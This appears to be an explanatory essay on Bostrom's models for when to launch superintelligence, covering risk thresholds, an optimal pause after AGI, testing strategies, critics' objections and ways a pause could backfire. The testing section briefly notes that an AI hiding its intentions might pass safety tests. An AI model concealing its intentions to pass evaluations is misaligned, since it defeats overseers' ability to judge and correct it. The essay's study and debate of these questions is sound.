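In the simplest model, the only choices are to launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Let *m*₀ be a person's annual risk of death before AGI and *m*₁ the annual risk after a successful launch. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after.

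Someone whose annual risk of death stays at *m* can expect to live another 1/*m* years. Never launching is therefore worth *q*₀/*m*₀, and launching is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Bostrom assumes that people today have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch of superintelligence they would have 1,400, which is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. If life is equally good before and after, the highest risk worth taking is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the limits would rise to 99% and 67%.

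In the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom denied that a 97% risk would be acceptable. The figure is only the risk at which launching stops raising average life expectancy compared with never launching, and supporters of a temporary pause don't want to put off launching forever.

### When waiting stops paying

Now suppose people can choose the launch date, and safety research reduces the risk at a steady relative rate *k*. If *k* is 0.1 per year, a 50% risk falls by about five percentage points in the first year and by a little less each year after.

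Consider waiting slightly longer, for a time *dt*, when the risk is *p*. Research cuts the risk by *kp* × *dt*, which is worth *kp* × *dt*/*m*₁ years of life, and people also live through the extra time *dt* itself. But a fraction *m*₀ × *dt* of them die while waiting, and each of those loses a 1 − *p* chance of living another 1/*m*₁ years. Waiting pays as long as *kp*/*m*₁ + 1 is greater than *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁, which simplifies to

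*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀)

Bostrom gets the same result by writing life expectancy as a function of the launch date and finding its maximum. If *p*₀ is the starting risk, the risk after *t* years is *p*₀ × *e*^(−*kt*). The best launch date is (1/*k*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *k*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)], when the risk equals the threshold above.

With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and *k* = 0.1, the threshold is 19.4%. A 50% risk takes about nine and a half years to fall that far. (Bostrom's table gives 9.4 years because it uses a fall of exactly 10% a year, which corresponds to a *k* of 0.105.) Waiting that long raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 900, even though a fifth of the people alive at the start die before the launch. At the threshold, another year of research would remove about 1.9 percentage points of risk, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four fifths of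 them would otherwise have survived the launch.

Bostrom's best waiting times for other cases are:

| Annual fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

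Slow progress often makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon finishes the job, so the longest waits usually fall in between.

The model overstates how many people would die during a wait, because it spreads deaths evenly over time. It converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a death rate of 2.5% a year, but only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, since most deaths come in old age. Putting the actual rate into the formula lowers the threshold to about 6% and lengthens the wait to about 21 years when the risk starts at 50%. That is too long, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but the right answer on Bostrom's other assumptions is probably well above nine and a half years.

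The best launch date also varies by person. By the same formula, someone with 10 years left to live would launch almost at once at a 50% risk, while someone with 60 years left would wait 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait.

He then adjusts the model in three steps, again using a 50% starting risk and 10% annual progress. Discounting future years by 3% a year makes a very long life count for less, so the best wait grows from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good, waiting postpones something better, and the best wait drops to 6.7 years. Adding risk aversion lengthens it to 8.4 years. Bostrom assumes that each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, so people would refuse a coin flip between doubling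 their remaining years and dying immediately. Discounting can also shorten the wait if life after the launch would be much better, because impatient people want it sooner.

### Why pause just after AGI arrives?

In the model so far, safety research is equally productive at every stage. Bostrom drops this assumption by dividing time into two phases. In Phase 1, before AGI exists, researchers make moderate progress. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause after AGI is built but before it is widely deployed. Like Shulman, Bostrom expects AI to help with safety research during this pause, and researchers would also have the real system to examine. He expects a burst of progress, then diminishing returns once they have solved the easier problems.

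In his scenarios, research in Phase 2 cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% for the next year. The rate then falls to 5% or 10% for five years, and to 2% after that. Research therefore removes almost half of the risk in the first 1.3 years, but less than a quarter of what is left over the next five years if the rate is 5%.

The table gives the best length of pause if AGI arrives in five years and safety research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. It includes the adjustments for discounting, quality of life and risk aversion.

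| Risk if launched today | Normal death rate | Death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 | Death rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | None |
| 20% | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 7.4 years | 1.3 years |
| 95% | 5.0 years | 13.6 years | 1.3 years |

A treatment for aging would make waiting much less harmful, while a major war or a wave of engineered diseases would make it more harmful. Bostrom thinks a sudden change around the arrival of AGI would more likely be for the worse, because new medicines need long trials and then take time to reach most people. His "normal" rate is still the inflated 2.5%. The real rate lies between those in the first two columns, so at a 50% risk the best pause is between 1.3 and 6.3 years.

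The figures 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in the table because Bostrom assumes that safety progress slows down at those points. The pause often ends when the next stage of research is too slow to be worth the wait. If he is right that safety research will go fastest once AGI exists, this is a good argument for saving the pause until then. But the finding that the pause should last months or a few years rests largely on his guess about how long this burst of fast safety research will last, and he offers no data for that guess. One LessWrong commenter objected that nobody has the faintest idea how to control superintelligence. If that is true, the burst might never come.

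Even the best pause leaves a lot of risk. If the risk is 50% today, it falls at Bostrom's rates to about 39% when AGI arrives and about 20% when the 1.3-year pause ends.

### Testing, and speeding up before AGI

Bostrom also considers a developer who doesn't know how dangerous the system is. The risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely at first. The developer runs a new test whenever research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing each test. The developer's best strategy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance.

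In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by two years. These tests are crude and can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They also work only if dangerous systems fail them more often than safe ones do, which might not be true of an AI that hides its intentions.

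If somebody could also control when AGI arrives, it would often be best to speed it up. In the same scenario with a 50% starting risk, Bostrom calculates that the best plan is to get AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, which is 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived. The risk at launch would be about 26% instead of 20%. If the starting risk is 80%, there is no reason to bring the launch forward in this scenario.

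Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to hurry to AGI is weaker than the advice to slow down afterwards, because it assumes that hurrying does not make AGI itself more dangerous. But in the race model he built with Armstrong and Shulman, teams in a hurry cut precautions. Bostrom thinks that people may have little control over when AGI arrives, and that small changes to the pause afterwards probably matter more.

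### Who and what the model leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström worries that policymakers will take the paper as a case for rushing, while Bostrom can always reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström also cares about future generations, and the model gives that preference no weight. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent, because a patient can refuse an operation and risks only one life.

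On LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit also expected people to quote the paper in favor of acceleration, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Bostrom said he wouldn't call the person-affecting view correct or endorse it all things considered, but that it could be part of a better view. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, complained that the paper often states its conclusions without saying that they assume the person-affecting view. Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That seems true, but as Habryka pointed out, people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to human extinction.

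Even a little concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. Another LessWrong commenter rebuilt the model with a 20% starting risk that falls 10% a year. In that case the best wait is eight months, and life expectancy is 1,120 years. People willing to give up a tenth of those years for future generations would wait 11 years instead, by which time the risk would be about 6%.

On a fully impersonal view, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that some other catastrophe comes first. In the earlier example, biotechnology and nanotechnology carried a combined risk of 9.75% over a century, or about 0.1% a year. If this annual rate replaces *m*₀ and a successful launch ends these other risks, waiting is worthwhile until the risk from AI falls to about 1%. From a 50% start, that takes 39 years. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, similarly found that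 risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept more. The formula leaves out Bostrom's earlier fear that such a long pause would never end.

Other commenters questioned the assumption of a 1,400-year life. One thought that Bostrom could just as well have picked a million years, which would favor launching immediately in nearly every case. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but in the waiting rule a million years would only raise the threshold from 19.4% to 20%. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, however, the threshold would fall to 6.7%, and the wait starting from a 50% risk would double to about 20 years. So people who doubt that superintelligence will cure aging, or that most of humanity would get the cure, should want a much longer pause.

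Critics also noticed that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. He replied that progress has been slow so far. Weaker AI might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause as late as possible.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If governments ignore the campaign and no catastrophe follows, the people who warned of one lose credibility. Campaigning could also alert governments to AI's strategic value, radicalize some supporters, or unite AI companies against safety researchers.

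If a pause does happen, it could add paperwork without improving safety. Developers might move to less cooperative countries or work in secret, and an exemption for national security would push the work towards the military. Countries that signed an agreement might cheat, or start a conflict by accusing others of cheating. A recession could make people more hostile to one another. A pause could also prolong exposure to dangers that better AI might reduce, and AI could jump suddenly if chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause. Finally, a pause could lead to totalitarian enforcement, waste political will, or become permanent.

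One LessWrong commenter replied that many items on Bostrom's list describe a failed pause, and that a successful one would also cover chips and algorithms and would end when there was global agreement to lift it. But governments can't know in advance whether a pause will succeed. Bostrom gives no probabilities, so his list is more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one.

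Another commenter feared the waiting could go on forever, because there will always be a new generation with 40 years left to live. The waiting rule avoids this problem, since the threshold stays the same while the risk falls. But people might not follow the rule. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who balks at cold water, because each time a launch date arrives they decide to wait a little longer.

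The risks also depend on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead for safety work, because this needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thought in early 2026 that any lead was only a few months. That might cover the initial 3.6-month burst of safety research in his model, but not the year of fast progress after it. A government moratorium could last longer, but it could also outlast its purpose, especially if it grew out of public hostility to AI. A strictly enforced global ban carries a greater risk of becoming permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

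Bostrom also describes a more limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close to being built, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centers were idle.
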